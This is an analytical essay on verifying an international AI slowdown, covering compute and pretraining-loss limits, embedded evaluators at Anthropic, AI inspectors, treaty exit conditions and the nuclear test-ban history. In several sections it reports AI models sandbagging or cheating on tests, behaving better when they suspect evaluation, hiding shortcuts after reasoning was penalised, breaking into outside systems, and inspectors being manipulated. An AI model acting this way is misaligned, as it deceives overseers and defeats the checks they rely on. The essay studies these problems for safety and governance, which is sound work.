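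Pretraining loss can reveal changes that a compute limit would miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. It finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Kaplan thinks a limit on loss has drawbacks that a complete set of rules would need to mitigate. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its products became much more capable. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, but rivals who wanted to compare their models would need a common text, and they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

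Limits on pace therefore need capability tests as well. Inspectors could run a test inside a sealed computing environment that accepts only code both sides have approved, and confirm that the tested model is the one the company uses. That would protect both sides' secrets, but the test also has to be good. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Scher adds that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A low score might mean that the model is weak, that the testers failed to draw out its abilities, or that it detected the test and deliberately underperformed, and only alignment research can rule out the last explanation.

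### Embedded evaluators

AI companies hold much of the evidence about how fast AI is developing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company report how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power. A company could report whatever suited it, so someone else has to check the reports.

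Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. They would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check that the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a test just before release is not enough. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on how well the company's own monitors and procedures work.

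Unlike AI evaluators, the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison act for a government, which can demand records and punish a bank that breaks the rules. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would bar people with ties like these from auditing a company.

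Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings.

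This was an improvement on the previous terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that under those terms METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports without this access, and that the company could have blocked publication. But the new terms are still voluntary. In November Amodei proposed that legislation should include embedded evaluators, which would answer part of Gyges' objection.

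Evaluators with access also need to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI safety is "putting the cart before the horse". There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the available tests. Evaluators can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but their ability to judge whether the model is safe depends on the state of alignment research.

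### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), shows what this kind of access can produce. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

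METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

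The access revealed facts that outsiders could not have known. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration is much clearer when internal models are included. With public models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the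 company's early-warning threshold.

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. He wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

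Anthropic's reason is fair, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help others do the same, and inspections that spread faster methods would weaken an agreement to slow down. However, a rival that reads the public report has to take METR's word for the result. American companies might accept that, but the Chinese government would have much less reason to trust a small American nonprofit whose staff have friends in the industry.

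The estimate may also be too imprecise for enforcing a limit. If an agreement had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier pace, METR's best estimate would have put the company in breach, but the company could have pointed to reasonable analyses that put it within the limit. Regulators would find it easier to enforce rules about things they can count, such as the share of computing power used for capability research, and could use estimates like METR's to judge whether those rules were working.

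Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and those employees need to know exactly what they may disclose and through which channel. If the company decides this only after they have spoken, cautious employees will say too little, even if the company acts in good faith. An agreement could set these rules in advance and have an outside body, rather than the employer, investigate alleged breaches.

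### AI systems as inspectors

Inspectors have to see information that its owners want to keep secret. A trusted AI system might solve this problem by examining a company's code, models and records inside a secure data centre and reporting only whether it had found a violation. Scher describes a system that would screen all of a company's code and might report that a program contains a new training algorithm, without revealing how the algorithm works. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a system trusted by both sides could also test models in this way.

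If this worked, it would remove one of the main obstacles to an agreement. The United States could let an AI inspector read American companies' research without giving Chinese officials anything they could copy. Inspection might also become much cheaper, since an AI system can read far more code than people can. In Gan's model, cheaper inspection makes an agreement last much longer.

The same secrecy makes the inspector's alignment essential. Others can check the reasoning in a human inspector's detailed report, but if an AI inspector reports only "no violation", the other country can check only the inspector itself. The company might have manipulated the inspector with misleading text hidden in the code, or one country might have trained it to overlook that country's violations. The inspector might also have aims of its own and sabotage the inspection, a possibility Scher takes seriously.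 Both sides would also need proof that the right system had examined everything it was supposed to.

Extra copies of the AI inspector would add little protection. If 20 human inspectors each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a violation, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 99.9%. But a disguise that fools one copy of the AI will probably fool the other 19 too. The two countries could plant known violations to see whether the inspector finds them, though a good score would be weaker evidence if the system could recognise such tests.

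The two sides could use an AI inspector without first solving the whole alignment problem. Its task is narrow and doesn't require the most capable model available, so they could choose an older one that researchers on both sides had studied for years. Each side could also supply its own inspector, with human experts stepping in whenever the two systems disagreed. These precautions would make a biased inspector less dangerous, but a weaker model might miss violations that a stronger one had helped to hide.

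Alignment researchers could probably do more for verification here than anywhere else, but other uses of their methods might undo some of the benefit. Methods that make an AI system a trustworthy inspector would probably also make it a trustworthy researcher, and a secret project could use those methods to advance with less fear of losing control. In Gan's model, an agreement may not survive if better safety methods also make racing less dangerous. Research aimed specifically at inspection, such as ways for two rivals to confirm that a model favours neither of them, would help a cheater much less.

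The table lists the main checks and the alignment research that each one needs.

| Check | What it can detect | Readiness | Alignment research it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Missing or undeclared chips | Could start now, given access | None |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that have moved | Needs more secure chips | None |
| Compute accounting, sensors and cable devices | Large training runs | Needs years of development | None, if the rule limits only computing power |
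| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects with human staff | Could start now | None today; later, AI systems that refuse to help break an agreement |
| Human review of research | New methods at declared companies | Partly ready | Ways to tell safety research from capability research |
| Limits on pretraining loss | Progress in the first stage of training | Companies have begun to publish figures | Milestones for understanding and monitoring models |
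| Capability tests | What a model can do | In use, but getting harder | Ways to tell whether a model is holding back |
| Embedded evaluators | Breaches of company rules, changes of pace | Began at Anthropic in 2026 | Little for checking pace; reliable measures of alignment for judging safety |
| AI inspectors | Violations hidden in secret code and data | Not ready | Systems that resist manipulation and report honestly, with evidence that both sides accept |

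## Whether alignment can be measured well enough to end a slowdown

Inspectors may be able to confirm that a country is limiting AI development, but that wouldn't show whether the limits are still needed. If governments slow AI down to give alignment researchers time, they need some way to judge when the researchers have made enough progress. Lifting the limits too early would waste much of the slowdown's benefit, while keeping them too long would delay the benefits of safe AI. In Gan's model, waiting also makes an agreement harder to maintain, because computing power builds up.

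Carlsmith expects fewer parties to join a slowdown with no planned exit, so better measurement of alignment could help governments start one years before they use those measurements to decide when to end it.

### Conditions for loosening the limits

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an agreement between China and the NATO countries might end. The agreement would cap the computing power developers may use to train a model. A relaxation condition is a term that loosens or ends the limits once the parties meet it. Finke envisions raising the cap in gradual steps.

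He looked for precedents in eight existing agreements, counting the two ozone treaties as one. None sets out conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mostly say how a single country may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. This may be because most of them deal with dangers, such as nuclear missiles, that nobody expected research to remove.

Finke rates seven kinds of condition by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real risk, even when people try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how clearly all parties can see that it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how well it protects each country's ability to withdraw if its view of AI changes. Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

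| Condition | When the limits loosen | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written in | Only when all parties consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | On a set date, unless the parties renew | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | When a party withdraws, citing such events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | After existing systems have caused little harm | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
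| Global AI project | Once countries have set up a joint project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | When safety research and society's defences have advanced far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | When the parties meet conditions written during the agreement | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The ratings are Finke's own judgements, and some look generous. For example, he gives the absence of incidents a medium score for accuracy, although he doubts that a lack of incidents while the limits are in place would show that AI is safe without them.

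Progress in preparedness is the only condition with a high score for accuracy, and the one that depends most on alignment research. Finke says how to measure it is an open problem. Governments could appoint a council of experts and ask it how likely a catastrophe would be without the limits. But a government might weigh the dangers differently from the council and resent having to follow its verdict. Alternatively, the council could judge solutions to a fixed list of problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to prize problems. That would be easier to check, but AI could still be dangerous in a way missing from the list.

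Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect AI to bring large economic gains. Less frightened governments would care more about proof and about being able to withdraw. Even frightened governments might want to rank verifiability higher. If American officials are sure that AI has become safe enough but Chinese officials cannot check, the two sides will struggle to agree to end the limits, however accurate the condition is.

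Since nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the limits, Finke recommends writing it later. The limits would apply for five years. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on its proposals after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. Any party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so if a country outside the agreement started building one, a member could give notice and be free to respond by the time it opened.

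The idea of leaving the details until later comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before agreeing on any cuts. Finke would have the limits take effect immediately and postpone only the terms for loosening them.

His plan has two weaknesses. The deadline favours any government that wants the limits gone, because such a government can reject every proposal and refuse an extension. Five years is also more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example can hold.

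### Working to the test

Meeting a condition for relaxing the limits could be worth billions of dollars to AI companies. Finke expects them to work hard to meet it whether or not that makes AI safer, while people who want to keep the limits might work just as hard to stop them. If the limits end on a set date, developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives. If they end after a period without incidents, someone who opposes lifting them can cause an incident on purpose. If they end only once a particular country joins a global project, that country can keep them in place by staying out.

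Even an honest test can be much easier to pass than its designers realise. In one test Finke describes, well-paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful content. They succeeded in many of the ten cases, but no tester succeeded in all of them. When the public was allowed to try, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the condition for passing had been that the system resist every tester in at least one case, it would have passed the first test but failed the second.

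Companies could also ruin a measure by training their models to do well on it. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any product. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use monitors to read it for signs of cheating. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning too.

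*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a run where a penalty reached the model's reasoning, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in that reasoning. But signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept discussing its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

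A rough calculation shows how badly this could mislead an auditor. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the total rose by 26%, the model would take 126 at the end and mention 80. An auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a 10% improvement, although the number of unmentioned ones had risen from 11 to 46.

Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But if low rates of admitted cheating could end a slowdown, companies would have a strong incentive to penalise it anyway. An agreement could forbid this, but inspectors would then need to see how companies train their models, which is one purpose of embedded evaluators. Anthropic has made a mistake like Google's. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes the company's disclosure that it had exposed its models' reasoning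 to similar pressure.

The people who write a condition also can't always know what to measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not exist yet. This is a good argument for Finke's plan to write the conditions later, and for letting the parties revise them afterwards.

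### Models that suspect a test

A model may game a test even if the company that built it does not. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it may be in a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability may behave more safely in tests than in real use, which would make its good behaviour in tests much weaker evidence of safety.

AI models now commonly consider whether they are being tested, which makes their alignment harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

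Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. If it behaves the same way in real use, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. But if the auditor trusts only the 4% of tests in which the model didn't mention that it might be being tested, just 40 are left, and at the same confidence level the model could be misbehaving in up to about 7% of cases. Getting back to 0.3% would take 25,000 tests. Even that may be too few, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

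This is close to the worst case. The danger comes from models that can tell tests from real use and behave differently in each. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it is one, and a model that suspected a test everywhere might behave well everywhere.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognize a test. The blogger akulakov describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. When researchers suppressed the activity inside the model that was associated with being tested, the model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse and slightly more deceptive. The effect was small but consistent, so ordinary tests had probably made the model look a little better than it was.

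AISI is trying to build tests that models are less likely to recognise as tests. One extends the auditing tool Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models suspect they are being tested much less often than they do with Petri itself. AISI also checks whether models can tell these simulations from records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It runs summaries of the real tasks through the simulation to work out whether models recognise the test from the task or the setting.

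Until such methods improve, a clean result will often leave it unclear whether a model is aligned. In January 2026 Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misalignment. But according to a passage of the system card quoted by Igor Ivanov, the model talked so often about being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted. However, it had tried only a limited number of situations, and it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they had recognised the tests.

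Capability tests can also mislead regulators about whether a model is under a limit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests. A model that cheats can look more capable than it is, while one that deliberately underperforms looks less capable.

Measurement may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent misbehaving. Many of these properties are weakening in new models, some faster than AISI expected. A full pause would give evaluators a chance to catch up, because the models would stop changing. Under pacing, evaluators would have to improve their methods faster than developers improved the models, and a cap on training compute alone might not slow developers enough for that.

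### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case combines many kinds of evidence into one argument, so auditors don't have to rely on any single test. Reviewers look for the argument's weakest step. Anthropic has been moving towards safety cases for some time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible".

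Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, one step higher than in February. Anthropic's argument has eight parts, including claims that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic also claims to have thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

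Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

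In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that automated research carried a very low risk of catastrophe.

An expert's best guess may be enough for a decision about current models, but it would be a poor basis for ending a slowdown. METR's main reason for thinking Anthropic's models are safe is that they are not very capable, and that reason stops applying once developers are free to build more capable ones. Anthropic's appeal to its experience with earlier models has a similar weakness, because the company warns that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

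A safety case for loosening the limits would have to cover models that nobody has built yet, and a good safety record would not be enough. The AI Futures Project suggested an illustrative ceiling of 1% a month on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe. To show from the record with 95% confidence that three companies were below that ceiling, governments would need more than eight years without a catastrophe, and the companies could not change their systems during that time.

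Researchers could provide stronger evidence by predicting, before each small increase in the cap, how the next models will behave and which safeguards will work on them. Their methods would deserve more trust if teams in both countries kept getting this right, and the cap would stay where it was if a prediction failed badly. Governments would not have to wait for certainty before raising the cap, just as the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in the 1970s did not wait for it before resuming.

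The evidence in a safety case also has to be complete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some records. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

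The larger search is fairly reassuring, and the planned outside review helped uncover the fourth incident. But a rival government would notice that Anthropic had used Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour.

It would also want to know who could change the standard. Anthropic's August report announced an updated threshold for automated research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records a critic's complaint that the company had dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company can reasonably revise its policy as it learns more, but a condition for relaxing a slowdown is of little use if one party can rewrite it alone.

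Finke hopes companies will develop their existing conditions for releasing models into standards that an agreement could use. Those conditions still need work. Cheng noted in the autumn that Anthropic's public roadmap for its safety work had no goal for alignment.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they could in principle avoid the problem of models that behave well only in tests. One of the conditions Finke sketches would require developers to build a capable model and completely explain its outputs in concepts people can understand. A harmful aim would be hard to hide in a model that met this condition.

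Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise test that researchers agree on. Finke also sketches an even stricter condition, which draws on a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Researchers would extract the algorithms a model has learned and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. Such a proof might rule out harmful output or put an upper limit on its probability. But Finke acknowledges that many AI developers treat provably safe systems as unachievable.

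If governments made either of these the condition for ending a slowdown and researchers never met it, the limits might last indefinitely, even if AI had become safe enough by other means. A condition that required only useful monitoring tools would be much easier to meet, but meeting it would not show how often the tools miss something.

### Progress the public can see and progress a rival can check

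Alignment progress is visible when ordinary people can notice it, for example because chatbots behave better or published test scores improve. It can be visible years before it is demonstrable, meaning that one party can prove it to another that suspects the first of lying.

Misuse prevention is a simple example. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours with a newer generation of models, about a 40-fold improvement. A voter could fairly take some comfort from that. But the testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tried, so a government worried about terrorists would conclude that a determined group could do the same in several hours.

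Alignment is harder to demonstrate than this, because testers know when a jailbreak has worked but may never learn that a model was only pretending to behave. The evidence is also hard to share. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report made METR's October reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In its November study of the pace of research at Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence the company had redacted could support several interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had access to that evidence and were still very unsure what it showed overall. Chinese officials would have less evidence and more reason to be suspicious.

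Competitors can accept a common assessor, at least on a small scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. But all four are American companies, subject to the same government and courts. Two rival states would probably each need their own assessors, who would run the same tests on the same models and compare the results.

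Because of this gap, false reassurance could end a slowdown before it achieves its purpose. Under Finke's plan, the pressure to lift the limits would probably peak around the fifth year, when a single government could refuse to extend the agreement.

Danger is much easier to demonstrate than safety. One well-documented break-in can convince people who disagree about almost everything else, while thousands of clean tests may not. Governments can therefore use the measurements available at the end of 2026 more easily to justify keeping limits than to decide when to lift them. If the United States and China signed an agreement now, they would probably have to set a review date, raise the cap in small steps, and use alignment test results to justify delaying an increase, not to prove that it was safe.

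## Nuclear arms control: what better verification achieved

For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each expected the other to cheat on arms control agreements. Both paid scientists to find better ways to detect violations, and their diplomats argued over the findings. Better verification let leaders accept agreements they would otherwise have refused, and it often determined what those agreements limited, but it rarely made leaders want an agreement. In the longest-running case, a ban on nuclear tests, seismologists had largely solved the technical problem of verifying one by the late 1960s, but governments didn't agree on a full ban until 1996.

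### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests made a test ban popular in the 1950s. Soviet leaders wanted to stop testing before discussing inspectors, while American leaders wanted a working system of checks before signing anything. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out what monitoring could do. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that experts could not settle a political question, but sent a delegation anyway. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces what followed.

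Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 and soon agreed that monitors could detect nuclear tests in the air and the sea from sound waves, radio signals and debris. A deeply buried explosion may leave no trace at a distance except seismic waves, and the experts had data from only one such explosion, an American test called Rainier. It had released 1.7 kilotons of energy, about a ninth as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

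Thousands of earthquakes a year send out similar waves, so detecting the waves is not enough to identify an explosion. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the ground rises first at some stations and sinks first at others. The experts relied on this difference, known as first motion, but they needed many stations to be sure because background noise can easily hide the first small movement.

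The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as small as 1 kiloton would take about 650 posts. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. That would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year. Western governments wanted an inspection after each of these, while the Soviet government wanted a veto. The experts left that question open.

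### The same data, opposite conclusions

New American tests that October undermined the agreement. In January 1959, US negotiators told the Soviet side that the network could identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the real number was close to zero.

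The two sides' scientists met again in November and December 1959 to discuss the new data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* found that each scientist's position matched his nationality. The two sides disagreed about which instruments to trust, which readings to leave out and how to draw a line through the rest. A 1-kiloton explosion had a seismic magnitude of 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet one. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as such an explosion, while the Soviets expected 3,000.

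Formulas that seismologists fitted decades later give a 1-kiloton explosion in Nevada a magnitude of about 3.9, roughly halfway between the two estimates. For the main Soviet test site, the formulas give 4.45, so tests there were easier to detect than even the Soviet delegation had argued.

American physicists also presented a way to cheat on a test ban. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity would press on the walls without permanently deforming the rock, which would make the seismic waves much weaker. Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, a physicist who wanted a test ban, defended the theory and later recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole".

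An American review panel thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed the effect but not its full size. Digging the cavity was also difficult. In 1962 American engineers planned a $3.2 million cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction, even though they did not have to keep the project secret.

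Barth finds no evidence that either delegation argued in bad faith. Bethe's role supports this for the Americans, because the theory damaged a treaty he wanted. But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built America's bombs, already had misgivings about a ban. The Air & Space Forces Association's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) described these misgivings and a wish for smaller and "cleaner" weapons a month before the US negotiators presented their new data. The technical doubts were probably sincere, but they also helped people who would have opposed a ban anyway.

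### Haggling over inspections

Because of these doubts, the US Defense Department raised government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, mostly through a research programme called Vela. The programme also planned a worldwide network of standard instruments. According to *Seismograph Diplomacy* (2020), the network grew to 120 stations, and Eastern Bloc organisations declined invitations to join. The network could still record Eastern Bloc tests, because strong seismic waves travel through the whole Earth.

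Vela's findings led the United States to ask for fewer inspections on Soviet territory. In 1960 it wanted about 20 a year. Researchers then found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100, and that only 10 to 15 events of that size would remain unexplained. By late 1962 the United States was willing to accept 8 to 10 inspections. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3, and the two sides did not agree on a number.

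Both the Soviet offer of three inspections a year and the American offer of eight could be defended. Suppose there were 12 unexplained events in a year and inspections were chosen at random. If one event was a secret test, three inspections would have a 25% chance of reaching it and eight would have a 67% chance. If three events were secret tests, the chance of inspecting at least one would be 62% with three inspections and 98% with eight. How many inspections were enough therefore depended on how many secret tests a cheating country would need, which seismologists could not tell the negotiators.

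Better detection also could not deal with a country that resumed testing openly. The three nuclear powers at the talks had stopped testing in late 1958 without any system of checks. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union began a long-prepared series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The US government had barred its weapons laboratories even from buying cable, in case that looked like preparation for a test. It carried out a small underground test two weeks after the Soviet series began but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. Gan cites a 1989 US assessment of a later treaty. The assessment treated collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. Seismologists could help mainly with collecting information.

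### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for a test ban, but Kennedy also needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that setting off a bomb in an underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales think the Senate would probably have rejected a ban on all tests even if the two leaders had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

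In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a test ban that covered only the air, space and the sea. Neither side needed inspectors to monitor it, the public feared fallout, and both militaries could go on testing underground. The negotiators finished in ten days, and their treaty does not mention verification. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the country kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

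The experts had agreed in 1958 that they could detect most of the tests that the treaty banned, but the political will to ban them came later. Eisenhower offered a partial ban in 1959, and Khrushchev refused it at the time.

The leaders had some political will to ban underground tests before seismologists could reliably tell the tests from earthquakes. The first-motion method turned out to be unreliable, but in the early 1960s seismologists found a better one, which was to compare the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. By the late 1960s this method would have let the United States monitor the kind of ban it had wanted in 1963, without the network planned in Geneva.

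No full ban followed, so doubts about detection were probably not the only obstacle in 1963. But the delay may have mattered too, because by the late 1960s weapon designers in both countries depended on large underground test programmes. The same discovery might have done more for a ban in 1958, when those programmes hardly existed. Alignment research may also produce good evidence too late to make an agreement possible, after companies and governments have come to depend on what the agreement would limit.

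### Measuring explosions together

In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was still stuck in the Senate under President Reagan because of arguments over Soviet cheating.

Geology explains part of the suspicion. An explosion at the Soviet test site produces stronger distant signals than the same explosion in Nevada. Under the later formulas, a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union was cheating. An analyst could make this mistake sincerely, although American scientists had known since a 1961 test in New Mexico that the relation between yield and magnitude varied by location.

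In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Both sides could then compare yields measured at close range with the distant seismic readings. The Senate approved the treaty in 1990. In this case political will came first, since neither government would have let the other's scientists in while relations were bad. The measurements then helped get the treaty ratified.

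Negotiations on a full nuclear test ban began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended. By then, four of the five main nuclear powers had stopped testing (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). The resulting 1996 treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not. Its monitoring network works anyway and detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

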